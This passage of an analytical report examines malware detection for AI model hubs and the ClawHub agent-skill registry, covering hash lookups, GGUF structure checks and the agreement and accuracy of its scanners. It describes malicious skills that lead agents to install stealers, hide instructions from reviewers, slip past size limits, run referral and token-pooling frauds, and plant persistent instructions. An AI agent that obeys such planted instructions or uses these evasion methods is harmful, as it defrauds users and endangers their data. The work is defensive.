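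To compare two fingerprints, ssdeep calculates the cheapest way of turning one string of characters into the other. Inserting or deleting a character costs 1, and replacing one costs 2. If the total cost is e, and the strings have lengths l₁ and l₂, the score is:

```
score = 100 × (1 − e / (l₁ + l₂))
```

Identical fingerprints score 100. Two 64-character fingerprints that differ in one replaced character score 100 × (1 − 2/128), or about 98. ssdeep gives a score of 0 if the fingerprints share no run of seven characters, which prevents many accidental matches.

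An ssdeep fingerprint of a 6.6 GB model has roughly 32 to 64 characters, so each character represents 100 MB or more. Mir2k's hidden program is only 11.47 MB, and the template is far smaller. If a model of this size had Mir2k's changes, the template edit would typically change one character near the start of the fingerprint, and the program would change one at the end. The malicious file would score between about 94 and 97 against the unmodified model.

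That result is correct, since the files are nearly the same, but it isn't much help because a site that blocked every close match to the malicious file would also block harmless copies of the model. The high score could still help an analyst who had identified one of versions B, C and D to find the others, provided that something else then separated them from version A.

Comparing the whole model with the hidden program in ssdeep would give a score of 0. ssdeep chooses a typical piece length based on file size, and it compares two fingerprints only if their piece lengths are equal or one is double the other. The piece length would be about 197 kilobytes for the program and at least 500 times that for the model.

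TLSH has the same difficulty. It counts short byte patterns throughout the file, sorts the counts into 128 buckets, ranks the buckets by count, and records which quarter of the ranking each one falls in. When TLSH compares two files, a bucket that has moved to the neighbouring quarter adds 1 to the distance between them, a move of two quarters adds 2, and a move from the top quarter to the bottom adds 6. Differences in file length and a few other properties also add to the distance. A distance near 0 means the files are very similar. Mir2k's program would make up less than 0.2% of a 6.6 GB file, so it would barely affect the counts.

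Both methods should work better on the program after a checker has extracted and unpacked it. If the attacker rebuilt it with small changes, its SHA-256 hash would be new, but its similarity hash would probably stay close to the old one. Faisal reports that about 10.25 MB of the program is a copy of Tor, legitimate software for anonymous communication. That is almost 90% of the total, so a match would still need interpretation, because a harmless program with the same copy of Tor might look very similar.

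### Checking whether the file contains unexplained data

A structural check doesn't require anyone to have seen the malware before. A GGUF file's header and its table of tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) give the position and size of everything the model needs. A checker can therefore calculate where the file ought to end:

```
expected end = start of weights + largest value of (tensor offset + tensor size)
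unexplained data = actual file size − expected end
```

For a normal file the answer should be zero, or a few bytes of padding. For Mir2k's first model it would be roughly 12 million bytes, from the program and the filler. Compressing the program makes the number smaller but does not hide the program. The check needs only the header and the file's total size, so it takes little more effort than a hash lookup, even for a very large model.

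SafeTensors already enforces such a rule. Its loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, which Düzgün notes prevents anyone from adding a program at the end. Local Model Watch reports a recommendation that hubs and inference engines reject GGUF files with data after the last tensor and strictly check the padding between parts. This seems a sensible rule for the Hub to adopt. The main uncertainty is how many harmless files it would reject, since some tools might leave unneeded data at the end. Malspark's scan must have produced evidence on this, and a published count of harmless files with unexplained data would help.

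The check can miss data that an attacker puts in places the format accounts for. Malspark showed in the laboratory that a file can hold extra data in enlarged padding and in parts of the weights that don't affect the model's calculations. A stricter check can catch oversized padding. Data hidden in the weights is harder to detect, because the file can still have exactly the right size and layout. A project called EvilModel had already stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights in 2021.

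A similar check would also have helped with an earlier case on the Hub. In January 2025, ReversingLabs, a software security company, reported two PyTorch models that contained malicious code but were not labelled unsafe. PyTorch normally packs a model as a ZIP archive, but these used 7z. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan, the Hub's pickle scanner, did not flag them.

The pickles inside were also broken, but the fault came after the malicious instructions, so Python would have run them before reaching it. Picklescan first checked that the whole file was valid. ReversingLabs tested this with two harmless pickles, one intact and one broken by a single extra byte. Both ran their code when loaded, but Picklescan warned only about the intact one and returned an error for the other.

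Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the 7z archives, and ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than a finished attack. A scanner would still have caught them if it warned users about any model that has the wrong packaging for its format or that it can't read to the end.

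Counting bytes would not catch the timdedid models, because nothing was added after their weights. Their templates need a separate check. One tool for this, according to its description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, analyses a template's structure without running it. It looks for conditions that depend on what a message says, rather than on who sent it or where it comes in the conversation. The timdedid templates fit this pattern well, because a phrase in the user's message triggers them.

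Mir2k's templates fit it less well because they add their instruction to every conversation. Many legitimate templates also add standing instructions, and some inspect messages for ordinary reasons, such as removing a model's earlier reasoning. A structural check can find the added text, but a person or a language model has to read it to decide whether it is malicious.

Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, avoids some of these judgements by rebuilding the file without the unexplained data. It replaces a malicious template and keeps the weights unchanged. Cornelißen had not tested the tool, and advised readers to inspect its code and run it in isolation because its repository was two days old. The rebuilt file has a new hash, so a threat database will have no record of it either.

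## ClawHub: uploading whole skill bundles to VirusTotal

ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal in February 2026, after researchers had found hundreds of malicious ones on the site. In one early audit, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from an AI agent running on OpenClaw. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign.

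The skills in that campaign offered things like cryptocurrency tracking, YouTube summaries and automatic updates. Their professional-looking documentation told users to install another program before using the skill, and that program was malware. The fake Yahoo Finance tool that VirusTotal examined seems to have belonged to the same campaign, because VirusTotal and Koi published identical hashes for the downloaded programs. VirusTotal (2026) also traced 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub user.

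Many of the skills led to the same few programs, so a hash lookup could easily recognise those programs, but not the skills themselves, which contained only the instructions to fetch them. The six malicious skills outside the campaign were more varied. For example, two hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code, and a weather tool copied the file where OpenClaw users keep their passwords and keys.

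By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills and Koi had identified 824 malicious ones. The proportion had fallen to just under 8%, but the number of malicious skills had more than doubled. If the registry's growth took about two weeks, publishers were adding roughly 500 skills a day, which is a lot for people to review by hand.

Other companies' figures differ, partly because they counted different things. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed. According to TechInformed, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys. Such flaws may be careless rather than malicious. VirusTotal's own analysis of more than 3,000 skills also found that many looked dangerous only because they were badly written. A scanner has to distinguish these from malicious skills when deciding what to block.

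### From upload to verdict

OpenClaw's founder Peter Steinberger, its security adviser Jamieson O'Reilly and VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero announced the new arrangement together. As OpenClaw describes it, ClawHub takes these steps when somebody publishes a skill:

1. It packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive and adds a file called _meta.json, which contains information about the publisher and the skill's version history.
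2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole archive.
3. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has a record that includes a Code Insight verdict, ClawHub uses that verdict immediately.
4. If VirusTotal has no record, or has one without a Code Insight verdict, ClawHub uploads the archive.
5. Code Insight reads the package and judges it benign, suspicious or malicious.
6. ClawHub approves a benign skill automatically, adds a warning to a suspicious one, and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
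7. ClawHub scans all active skills again every day.

No person has to look at the skill, so the registry can keep up with hundreds of uploads a day, but a single mistaken "benign" verdict is enough to approve malware. A mistaken "malicious" verdict blocks an honest publisher, who can email OpenClaw and ask for a review. Suspicious skills remain available for what OpenClaw calls transparency, so users decide whether to use them. Each skill's page shows the result and links to VirusTotal's full report.

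The scan runs in the background after the publisher submits the skill. OpenClaw did not specify in its announcement whether users could download a new skill before the scan returned a verdict.

### Why the ZIP must be deterministic

Two ZIP archives can contain the same files and still have different hashes. A ZIP archive records when each file was last changed, and the files can appear in any order. Compression software can also encode the same data in more than one way. If ClawHub packed the same skill twice, five minutes apart, and its software stamped each archive with the current time, a few bytes would differ and the hashes would be unrelated.

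OpenClaw avoids this by using the same timestamps and compression settings every time. This makes the packaging deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same archive, byte for byte. ClawHub can then rebuild the archive from the skill's files and get the hash that VirusTotal has on record.

Without this step, the lookup would almost never succeed. Koc and colleagues counted about 67,000 public skills on 31 May. If ClawHub repacked them for its daily scan and every archive got a new hash, it would have to upload all 67,000 each day and wait for Code Insight to analyse them again. Keeping the original archives, or just a list of their hashes, would also solve the problem.

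### A lookup that works mostly as a cache

ClawHub puts _meta.json inside the archive, so its contents affect the hash. OpenClaw doesn't discuss the consequences, but it seems to follow that if a second account publishes an exact copy of a skill, the hash will differ because the publisher information does. The hash should also change when a publisher releases a new version without changing any of the skill's own files.

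| Event | Expected hash of the archive | Expected result of the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub checks the same version again | Unchanged | VirusTotal has a record |
| The publisher edits a file and releases a new version | New | No record |
| The publisher releases a new version with the same files | New, because the version data changed | No record |
| Another account publishes an exact copy | New, because the publisher data changed | No record |

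If this inference is right, a match usually means that ClawHub has already sent the same version of the same skill to VirusTotal, so the lookup works mostly as a cache that saves ClawHub from repeating an analysis. It would rarely identify a malicious skill that ClawHub had not seen before. Hugging Face's lookup, by contrast, can match a copied model under any account.

VirusTotal's antivirus engines generally scan all the files in an archive, Koc and colleagues explain, so they can detect known malware inside an uploaded skill whatever the archive's hash. But when a campaign publishes one skill from many accounts, Code Insight analyses it again for each account, and its verdicts might differ.

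ClawHub could easily fix this by computing a second hash that leaves out _meta.json, so exact copies of a blocked skill would match at once. It is also reasonable to keep publisher information in the package that Code Insight reads, since identical files can deserve different verdicts. For example, a skill that asks for a customer's bank login is less worrying if the bank published it.

Users may have trouble repeating the lookup themselves. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a page of ClawHub's documentation, describes tests on one published skill and notes that the ZIP the public can download is not the one sent to VirusTotal. Someone who hashes the download and searches for it may therefore find no record, even though VirusTotal has analysed the skill. The link on the skill's page avoids this problem.

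### What a daily re-scan can find

OpenClaw presents the daily scans as a way to detect a clean skill that later becomes malicious. A published version's files, and therefore its hash, should not change. If each daily scan repeated the steps for a new skill, the lookup would find the existing record, and ClawHub would receive the old Code Insight verdict again. The verdict could change only if VirusTotal had reanalysed the archive in the meantime or if ClawHub requested a new analysis. OpenClaw does not explain in its announcement which of these happens.

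A fresh analysis would help if antivirus engines could now detect something in the package that they had missed before, or if Google had improved the model behind Code Insight. It would help less if the skill contained a link from which the agent fetches instructions, and the attacker changed the page at that link. Neither OpenClaw nor VirusTotal mentions Code Insight following such links, so Code Insight probably processes the same harmless-looking text each time.

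Blocking a skill also does not remove it from computers that already have it. VirusTotal described a skill whose installer added reminders to the files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. Deleting the skill might leave those reminders in place, where they would keep influencing the agent. The skill's own text described it as benign, but an attacker could use the same method to weaken an agent's safety rules permanently.

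### Does this go further than Hugging Face's lookup?

OpenClaw says in its announcement that Hugging Face uses hash lookups and that ClawHub's integration "goes further" by uploading full bundles for Code Insight to analyse. Quintero is apparently also the bquintero who co-wrote the Hugging Face announcement, so he was in a good position to compare the two systems.

The claim is correct for new files, because a newly published skill gets an analysis even if nobody has seen it before. But the comparison covers only the two VirusTotal integrations, not the Hub's other scanners.

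ClawHub can upload everything because skills are tiny. In the dataset that Koc and colleagues released, the files that accompany the main instruction documents of more than 13,000 skills total 278.9 MB. A single small language model can be larger than that, so uploading every new model on the Hub would involve far more data. No current language model could read billions of numerical weights and work out what they do, either.

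Code Insight uses Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, to read the package and predict what the skill does without running it. OpenClaw writes that the resulting summary describes what the code "actually does". The prediction may well be right, but nobody has observed the skill contacting a server or opening a file.

OpenClaw acknowledges in its announcement that scanning is "not a silver bullet" and that a clean result doesn't mean a skill is safe. One example it gives is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that gets an AI system to follow their instructions. Such text will not match a virus signature or appear in a threat database. The Hacker News (2026) reported this as a warning that some cleverly concealed prompt injections might get through.

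These examples are a little odd because they describe the weaknesses of antivirus engines and hash lookups, whereas Code Insight is supposed to notice harmful instructions in ordinary language. Its own weakness is that it has to read text written by the attacker, who can mislead it or hide the important part. Attackers have been trying the second approach. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills.

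### Five malicious skills that ClawHub did not block

Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that were still available for download. The main checks during that period were VirusTotal and ClawHub's own review system, ClawScan.

| Skill | Where the harm came from | What ClawHub displayed in mid-May |
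|---|---|---|
| Two assistants for users of TradingView, a site for financial charts | A web page outside the package | A pass for one and no verdict for the other |
| A tool for connecting to Reddit, Spotify and other services | A very large file inside the package | A pass from VirusTotal |
| An adviser on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges | Instructions to recommend products that paid the publisher | Not reported |
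| A tool for launching a cryptocurrency token | Instructions to send money to the operator | Not reported |

The TradingView assistants told the agent to complete a setup step before using the skill. The step led to a web page with further instructions, and following them installed a program that steals data from Macs. The attacker could change the page or the program without touching the skill, so neither checking the hash nor rereading the package would reveal the change.

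That doesn't fully explain the failure, because the suspicious setup step was in the package. Unit 42 writes that the same pattern appeared in more than 300 skills from the campaign Koi had reported in February. Code Insight also detected it in the fake Yahoo Finance tool. The stealer and its server were new, but a scanner could have detected that the skill was sending people to an unrelated page to run something without a record of either.

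It is unclear which part of the system failed, because Unit 42 gives the overall result that ClawHub displayed but not Code Insight's verdict on each skill. Code Insight may have classified the text differently this time, or it may have issued a warning that did not affect the overall result. The publisher uploaded both skills on 17 May, so they are better evidence of a failure in the initial check than in the daily scans.

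The attacker padded a text file with meaningless characters until it exceeded scanners' size limits. The harmful instructions were at the beginning, where a person opening the file would see them immediately. Many scanners skip unusually large files to save time and memory. This can be sensible, but a scanner shouldn't display a skipped file as having passed.

JFrog had publicly reported this skill in March. It was still available in mid-May, at least six weeks later, and still had a pass from VirusTotal. If ClawHub's daily scans ran as announced, more than 40 of them left that wrong result unchanged. In its text, Unit 42 describes ClawScan's review as still in progress, but a screenshot shows a pass.

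This case should be easy to prevent. The accompanying files in the dataset from Koc and colleagues average less than 5 KB, so a text file thousands of times that size is suspicious for its size alone. ClawHub could reject such files, or scan only the beginning and mark the result as incomplete.

**Fraud through plain instructions.** The financial adviser skill supposedly compared products for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any question, and always use the list's referral links, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could replace the products at any time, and users would receive the new recommendations as if they were the agent's own advice.

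Referral links aren't malicious in themselves, and many honest websites earn money from them. But the skill presented paid promotion as a comparison, which an antivirus engine has no reason to flag. Checking the domain might have helped, since Unit 42 says it had appeared in earlier campaigns that tampered with what people copied and pasted.

The token tool got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. The operator could then sell at a profit. Unit 42 does not give a figure for the losses.

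Agents could carry out both schemes by following the skill's openly stated instructions. To detect the fraud, a reviewer would have to work out who benefited and whether the user would have agreed. Running the skill in a sandbox would record the payments and web requests but would not show either.

Five skills are too few to estimate how often the pipeline failed, and Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many malicious ones ClawHub had blocked. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against malicious skills, including a product from Koi, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ClawHub's checks are inadequate. But OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts that Unit 42 named, which suggests it accepted the findings.

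### ClawScan and SkillSpector

ClawScan was already running when Unit 42 found these skills. Like Code Insight, it used a language model to read a skill's package. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows a verdict from 25 February, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rated a skill benign with medium confidence. The model compared the skill's stated purpose with its code, requirements and instructions, and flagged a few privacy issues for users to check.

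OpenClaw and NVIDIA announced a larger version in June. OpenClaw says its first attempt used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for risks specific to AI agents. Codex caught some attackers, but OpenClaw had kept the system closed and decided that one registry could not deal with such a new problem alone.

In the June version, ClawHub's static analysis, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector each examine a new skill. A Codex agent then reviews their results along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and gives a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw calls this last step ClawScan, and also uses that name for the whole process.

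NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is a security scanner made for agent skills. It uses fixed rules and a language model to look for hidden instructions, risky code, unnecessary permissions and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it contains. It is suited to checking for, say, a skill that offers to summarise a user's logs but also sends them to a stranger.

SkillSpector's findings do not block a skill by themselves, which is sensible because many useful skills need powerful permissions. A tool that publishes articles must be able to log in and post, and a tool that manages servers may be able to delete them. OpenClaw mentions one skill with 173 SkillSpector findings that ClawScan labelled suspicious rather than malicious. The three scanners rarely flag the same skills, so ClawScan often has to resolve their conflicting results.

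The June system also gives each skill a Skill Card, which lists the publisher, the skill's capabilities, its source and ClawScan's findings. ClawHub checks this information itself rather than relying on the publisher's description. OpenClaw says a skill must now go through this process before it appears in the catalogue, so it can no longer be published before it has a verdict, as may have been possible under the February system.

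OpenClaw's June post calls traditional malware scanning "a relatively solved problem" and presents agent-specific risks as the hard part. Unit 42's cases only partly support this, because ClawHub still had trouble with known attacks packaged in an unfamiliar form. The two fraud schemes were agent-specific, but the other three skills tried to install ordinary password-stealing malware, and two of those used a method that researchers had described months earlier.

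The new scanners should help with some of the gaps Unit 42 found. A reviewer that compares a skill's purpose with its contents might notice that a charting assistant has no reason to send users to an unrelated page. Content that changes after the review is harder to catch. Later in June, Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security company AIR had got a harmless test skill past NVIDIA's and Cisco's scanners. AIR said the skill had reached 26,000 agents.

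A review of this depth takes far longer than a hash lookup. In its diagnostic tests, OpenClaw allows each ClawScan process up to 15 minutes. One test case, a skill with a single instruction file of less than 8 KB, had timed out on the live system, so even small skills can fail to get a result. ClawHub's documentation includes separate "Pending" and "Error" labels for unfinished and failed audits, which is much clearer than marking an unread file as passed.

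### VirusTotal's shrinking role

In February, Code Insight's verdict decided whether ClawHub approved, marked or blocked a skill. By June, VirusTotal was one of several inputs to ClawScan. An early version of OpenClaw's documentation on ClawHub audits describes VirusTotal as "malware telemetry", meaning background evidence that does not replace ClawHub's own review.

The same version shows how the audit page reported VirusTotal's results, for example "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean". If ClawHub had no counts from the antivirus engines, the page displayed "No VirusTotal findings". A user could easily take this to mean the skill was clean, when it might mean that no engine had returned a result.

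OpenClaw released ClawScan as an open-source tool over the summer. The July version of *ClawScan* (2026) includes a configuration that OpenClaw says matches ClawHub's own. It uses SkillSpector, static analysis and a GPT-5.5 reviewer, but not VirusTotal. Users can add VirusTotal, but this option only looks up the hash of a single file and skips folders. Since a skill is normally a folder, the option is closer to Hugging Face's lookup than to the full uploads OpenClaw announced in February.

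VirusTotal may have continued to run on ClawHub outside that configuration. A later version of OpenClaw's documentation still lists it, next to a new scanner called A.I.G from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A.I.G checks a skill's instructions for known vulnerability patterns and passes its findings to ClawScan. Like SkillSpector, it cannot block a skill on its own.

A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains it until Tencent fixes the problem. ClawHub handles this limitation better than it handled the padded file. The rule inconveniences some honest publishers, but it prevents attackers from passing the check by using a format the scanner can't read.

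The newest documentation no longer mentions VirusTotal among the audit's components or the evidence that ClawScan considers. It lists SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's own risk analysis. OpenClaw does not appear to have announced an end to the partnership, and the documentation does not date the change. ClawHub may still upload skills to VirusTotal without showing the results, but the simplest explanation is that VirusTotal no longer contributes to ClawHub's verdicts.

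If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has lost the antivirus engines' results. Those engines were poor at assessing written instructions, but in the snapshot of 31 May, VirusTotal had flagged most of the skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged very few. A.I.G and SkillSpector focus on risks from agents' instructions and permissions, so they may not be good substitutes for VirusTotal in detecting an ordinary trojan inside a skill.

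## How often ClawHub's scanners agree, and how often they are right

Two studies examined the scanners ClawHub ran in mid-2026, when its audits still included VirusTotal. Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared the results of VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with the judgement of two human reviewers on a much smaller sample. The scanners rarely flagged the same skills, and each missed more than a third of the skills that worried the reviewers.

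### How much the flags overlap

Koc and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if a scanner's status for it was "suspicious" or "malicious". Any other status, including an error or a missing result, counted as not flagged. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the total.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
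| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.19% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.17% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the 35,600 flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from one scanner only. To compare the scanners in pairs, Koc and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of skills that both scanners flagged divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. It is 1 if the two scanners flag exactly the same skills and 0 if they have none in common. For VirusTotal and SkillSpector, it works out as follows:

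```
both flagged    = 2,818 + 468             = 3,286
either flagged  = 5,225 + 32,856 − 3,286  = 34,795
Jaccard index   = 3,286 / 34,795          = 0.094
```

Static analysis and SkillSpector both flagged 10.4% of the skills that at least one of them flagged, the highest overlap of any pair of scanners. For VirusTotal and static analysis, the overlap was 6.5%.

Two of these values overstate the disagreement because SkillSpector flags almost half of all skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, their index would have been only 5,225/32,856, or 0.16. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those that static analysis flagged. Chance alone would give about 49%, so SkillSpector agrees with both more often than chance would predict, though not by much in VirusTotal's case. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one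 scanner flagged, so the 81.9% figure mostly reflects how readily it flags skills.

VirusTotal and static analysis are easier to compare because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Their index could have been as high as 0.85, so the actual value of 0.065 is much stronger evidence of disagreement. Their flags overlapped on 586 skills, compared with about 343 expected if both had flagged skills at random. Koc and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It lies between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs.

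Scanners also disagree about skills on another registry, Skills.sh. *Context Matters* (2026) compares five scanners on 27,111 skills there. Four scanners flagged 168 of the skills, and all five flagged 33. Agreement was low even when measured as the probability that one scanner flags a skill given that another has, which is less sensitive than the Jaccard index to a scanner that flags far more skills than the rest.

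### Which skills the scanners flagged

Low agreement doesn't show which scanner is right. For that, Koc and colleagues could compare each scanner only with ClawScan's final verdict on the skill:

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Final verdict malicious | Final verdict suspicious | Final verdict clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 150 | 3,228 | 1,847 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 26 | 3,053 | 1,355 |
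| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 14 | 19,209 | 13,633 |
| *All skills in the dataset* | | 206 | 25,504 | 41,743 |

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict (72.8%), but those 150 made up only 2.9% of its 5,225 flags. The second percentage is much lower because malicious verdicts are rare. About one skill in 327 received one, compared with one in 35 of the skills VirusTotal flagged, so a flag was informative but far from conclusive. If ClawHub had blocked every flagged skill, it would have blocked 12 clean skills for each malicious one.

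The other 3,228 flags are hard to classify as right or wrong, since ClawHub uses "suspicious" to mean that someone should review a skill before trusting it. For example, a known OpenClaw maintainer's skill for controlling a Roku television device received this verdict because it also accepted commands through channels it didn't clearly disclose.

Koc and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each tool examines. A password stealer among a skill's files should trigger VirusTotal, while instructions that give an agent too much access should trigger SkillSpector. One skill that uses the user's existing login to copy meeting notes to their computer received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 and a clean verdict. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct because the skill is open about what it does, but the user is still accepting a risk.

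SkillSpector's warnings about data exfiltration (sending data elsewhere) are slightly more common among suspicious skills than clean ones, appearing on 3.9% and 2.9% respectively. The dataset has many more clean skills, so the warnings still appear on more clean skills in total, 1,196 against 996. A clean skill may have a good reason to send data elsewhere, such as an email summariser that posts to a chat channel.

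SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills and reported no issues for the other 192. On average, it found 0.57 issues in a malicious skill and 1.9 in a clean one. This is harder to explain than a failure to detect malware, because SkillSpector should still have found the minor issues it finds in ordinary skills. In the 24 sample rows on Koc and colleagues' dataset page, it passed 14 skills, and 8 of those had one or two minor issues.

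More likely, SkillSpector never produced a result for many of the 192. The dataset has no SkillSpector result for 1,231 skills. It also seems to record missing scans as zero findings, since one sample row has no status for static analysis but a finding count of 0. ClawHub might have blocked the unscanned skills before SkillSpector examined them. Counting the missing SkillSpector results among the 206 in the public dataset would test this explanation. If most are missing, the figure of 14 doesn't measure how well SkillSpector detects malicious skills.

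OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the final verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so a VirusTotal flag could have led to a malicious verdict. This makes the 72.8% figure partly circular. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts are not ground truth and call the dataset a "silver standard". They say people have confirmed some of the malicious skills, but they didn't release those labels.

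A malicious verdict doesn't always mean malware. One browser-automation skill received it for openly promoting ways to bypass CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which could harm website owners rather than the person installing the skill. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206 skills, and ClawScan based its verdicts on those 50 on other information, such as the publisher and the skill's moderation history.

### What VirusTotal's status records

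Koc and colleagues say VirusTotal contributes signature and reputation evidence from antivirus engines and website-reputation services. In its February announcement, however, OpenClaw gave the decisive role to Code Insight. The records suggest that the study's "VirusTotal" status mostly reflects Code Insight, at least when that status is "suspicious".

VirusTotal's status is "suspicious" for three of the 24 skills in the sample rows, although none of the 55 to 66 engines that examined each one detected anything. The summary of the dataset's training portion shows that no engine returned a "suspicious" result for any skill, so the label cannot have come directly from an engine. All three are listed with no files besides their instructions, but ClawScan's summary of one mentions a helper script, so the list may be incomplete.

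ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026), a page about a skill called ClawGuard, shows the connection explicitly. It lists a "suspicious" verdict from 30 April, gives the source as "palm", and prints Code Insight's reasoning below. (PaLM was an earlier family of Google language models, and ClawHub's documentation uses "Code Insight/Palm" as a single name.) ClawGuard monitors OpenClaw and restarts it when necessary. Code Insight flagged it because it installs a permanent background service, edits OpenClaw's configuration and can send error logs to other people. According to the printed reasoning, these abilities fit the skill's purpose but are powerful enough to be dangerous if an attacker gained control. This is the same kind of judgement that SkillSpector makes, and it does not involve recognising known malware.

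ClawHub's code appears to have worked this way from early on. In March, the contributor Shuai-DaiDai (2026) reported in *fix(vt): sync scan status from AV engines when Code Insight unavailable* that the functions collecting VirusTotal's results checked only for a Code Insight verdict, so a skill stayed "pending" indefinitely if the engines had finished but Code Insight had not. Shuai-DaiDai proposed using the engines' counts then. ClawHub seems to have adopted something similar, because one sample row has a clean status based on 66 engines that found nothing, with no Code Insight verdict.

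The VirusTotal status therefore combines Code Insight verdicts with engine detections, and neither study separates the two. In Xiong and Zhang's data, VirusTotal labelled 4,643 skills suspicious and 210 malicious. Most of the suspicious labels probably came from Code Insight, unless ClawHub also labelled skills suspicious when only a few engines detected them. The malicious labels could have come from either source. The engines were of some use, since 22 of them detected at least one skill in Koc and colleagues' dataset. Researchers could separate the two sources by counting how many of the 5,225 flagged skills had no engine detections.

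If most of the skills VirusTotal flagged had no engine detections, Koc and colleagues' explanation for the disagreement, that the scanners examine different parts of a skill, is weaker than it looks. VirusTotal and SkillSpector would often be two language-model systems reading much the same text, and different instructions and thresholds could explain the disagreement equally well. ClawHub did treat engine detections and Code Insight verdicts differently. According to its *Security + Moderation* documentation page, from around May, engine detections remained visible as security evidence, but a Code Insight verdict was advisory and could no longer hide a skill by itself.

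### Comparing the scanners with human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang's comparison is more useful for judging accuracy because the reviewers did not see the scanners' results. They started with a 22 June copy of the registry, which contained 65,175 skills. VirusTotal, static analysis and a language-model scanner had all returned usable results for 61,990 of them. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of those, and all three flagged 446.

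Xiong and Zhang kept only the 276 skills whose version and files exactly matched an archive from 20 March, so that reviewers and scanners would be assessing the same files. They checked the matches with SHA-256 hashes. They then grouped the flagged skills by which scanners had flagged them, and the unflagged skills by how much privileged access they seemed to involve. From these groups they randomly sampled 180 skills, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged.

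The two reviewers had seven and five years of experience. Each labelled all 180 skills alone, and they then discussed their disagreements. They agreed to flag 69 and pass 111. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern, for instance about privacy or money, that a person ought to review. They did not flag a skill just for having a powerful ability if that ability was properly disclosed and adequately safeguarded.

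Xiong and Zhang calculated three rates for each scanner. Precision is the share of the scanner's flags that the reviewers agreed with. Sensitivity is the share of the skills flagged by the reviewers that the scanner also flagged, and specificity is the share of the skills passed by the reviewers that the scanner also passed. They weighted each sampled skill by the number of skills it represented in the pool, so the results estimate performance on all 276. Brackets show 95% intervals.

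| Rate | Language model | Static analysis | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |
| Sensitivity | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) |
| Specificity | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) |

Together, these rates imply that the reviewers would have flagged about 107 of the 276 skills. They would have agreed with about 65 of the 97 flags from the language-model scanner, about 23 of the 31 from static analysis, and about 27 of the 53 from VirusTotal. Since the reviewers objected to 39% of the pool, a scanner that flagged skills at random would have a precision of about 39%, which is at the bottom of VirusTotal's interval.

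Skills that pass all three scanners are probably the most important group for users, because a user who sees no warnings is likely to install the skill. Xiong and Zhang estimate that the reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of these skills, or about 37 of the 154 unflagged skills in the pool. In broadly similar data from Koc and colleagues, ClawScan rated 17% of the skills that no scanner had flagged as suspicious or malicious. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) points out that agreement among scanners on low risk is not independent evidence, since scanners that look for the same things can also miss the same things.

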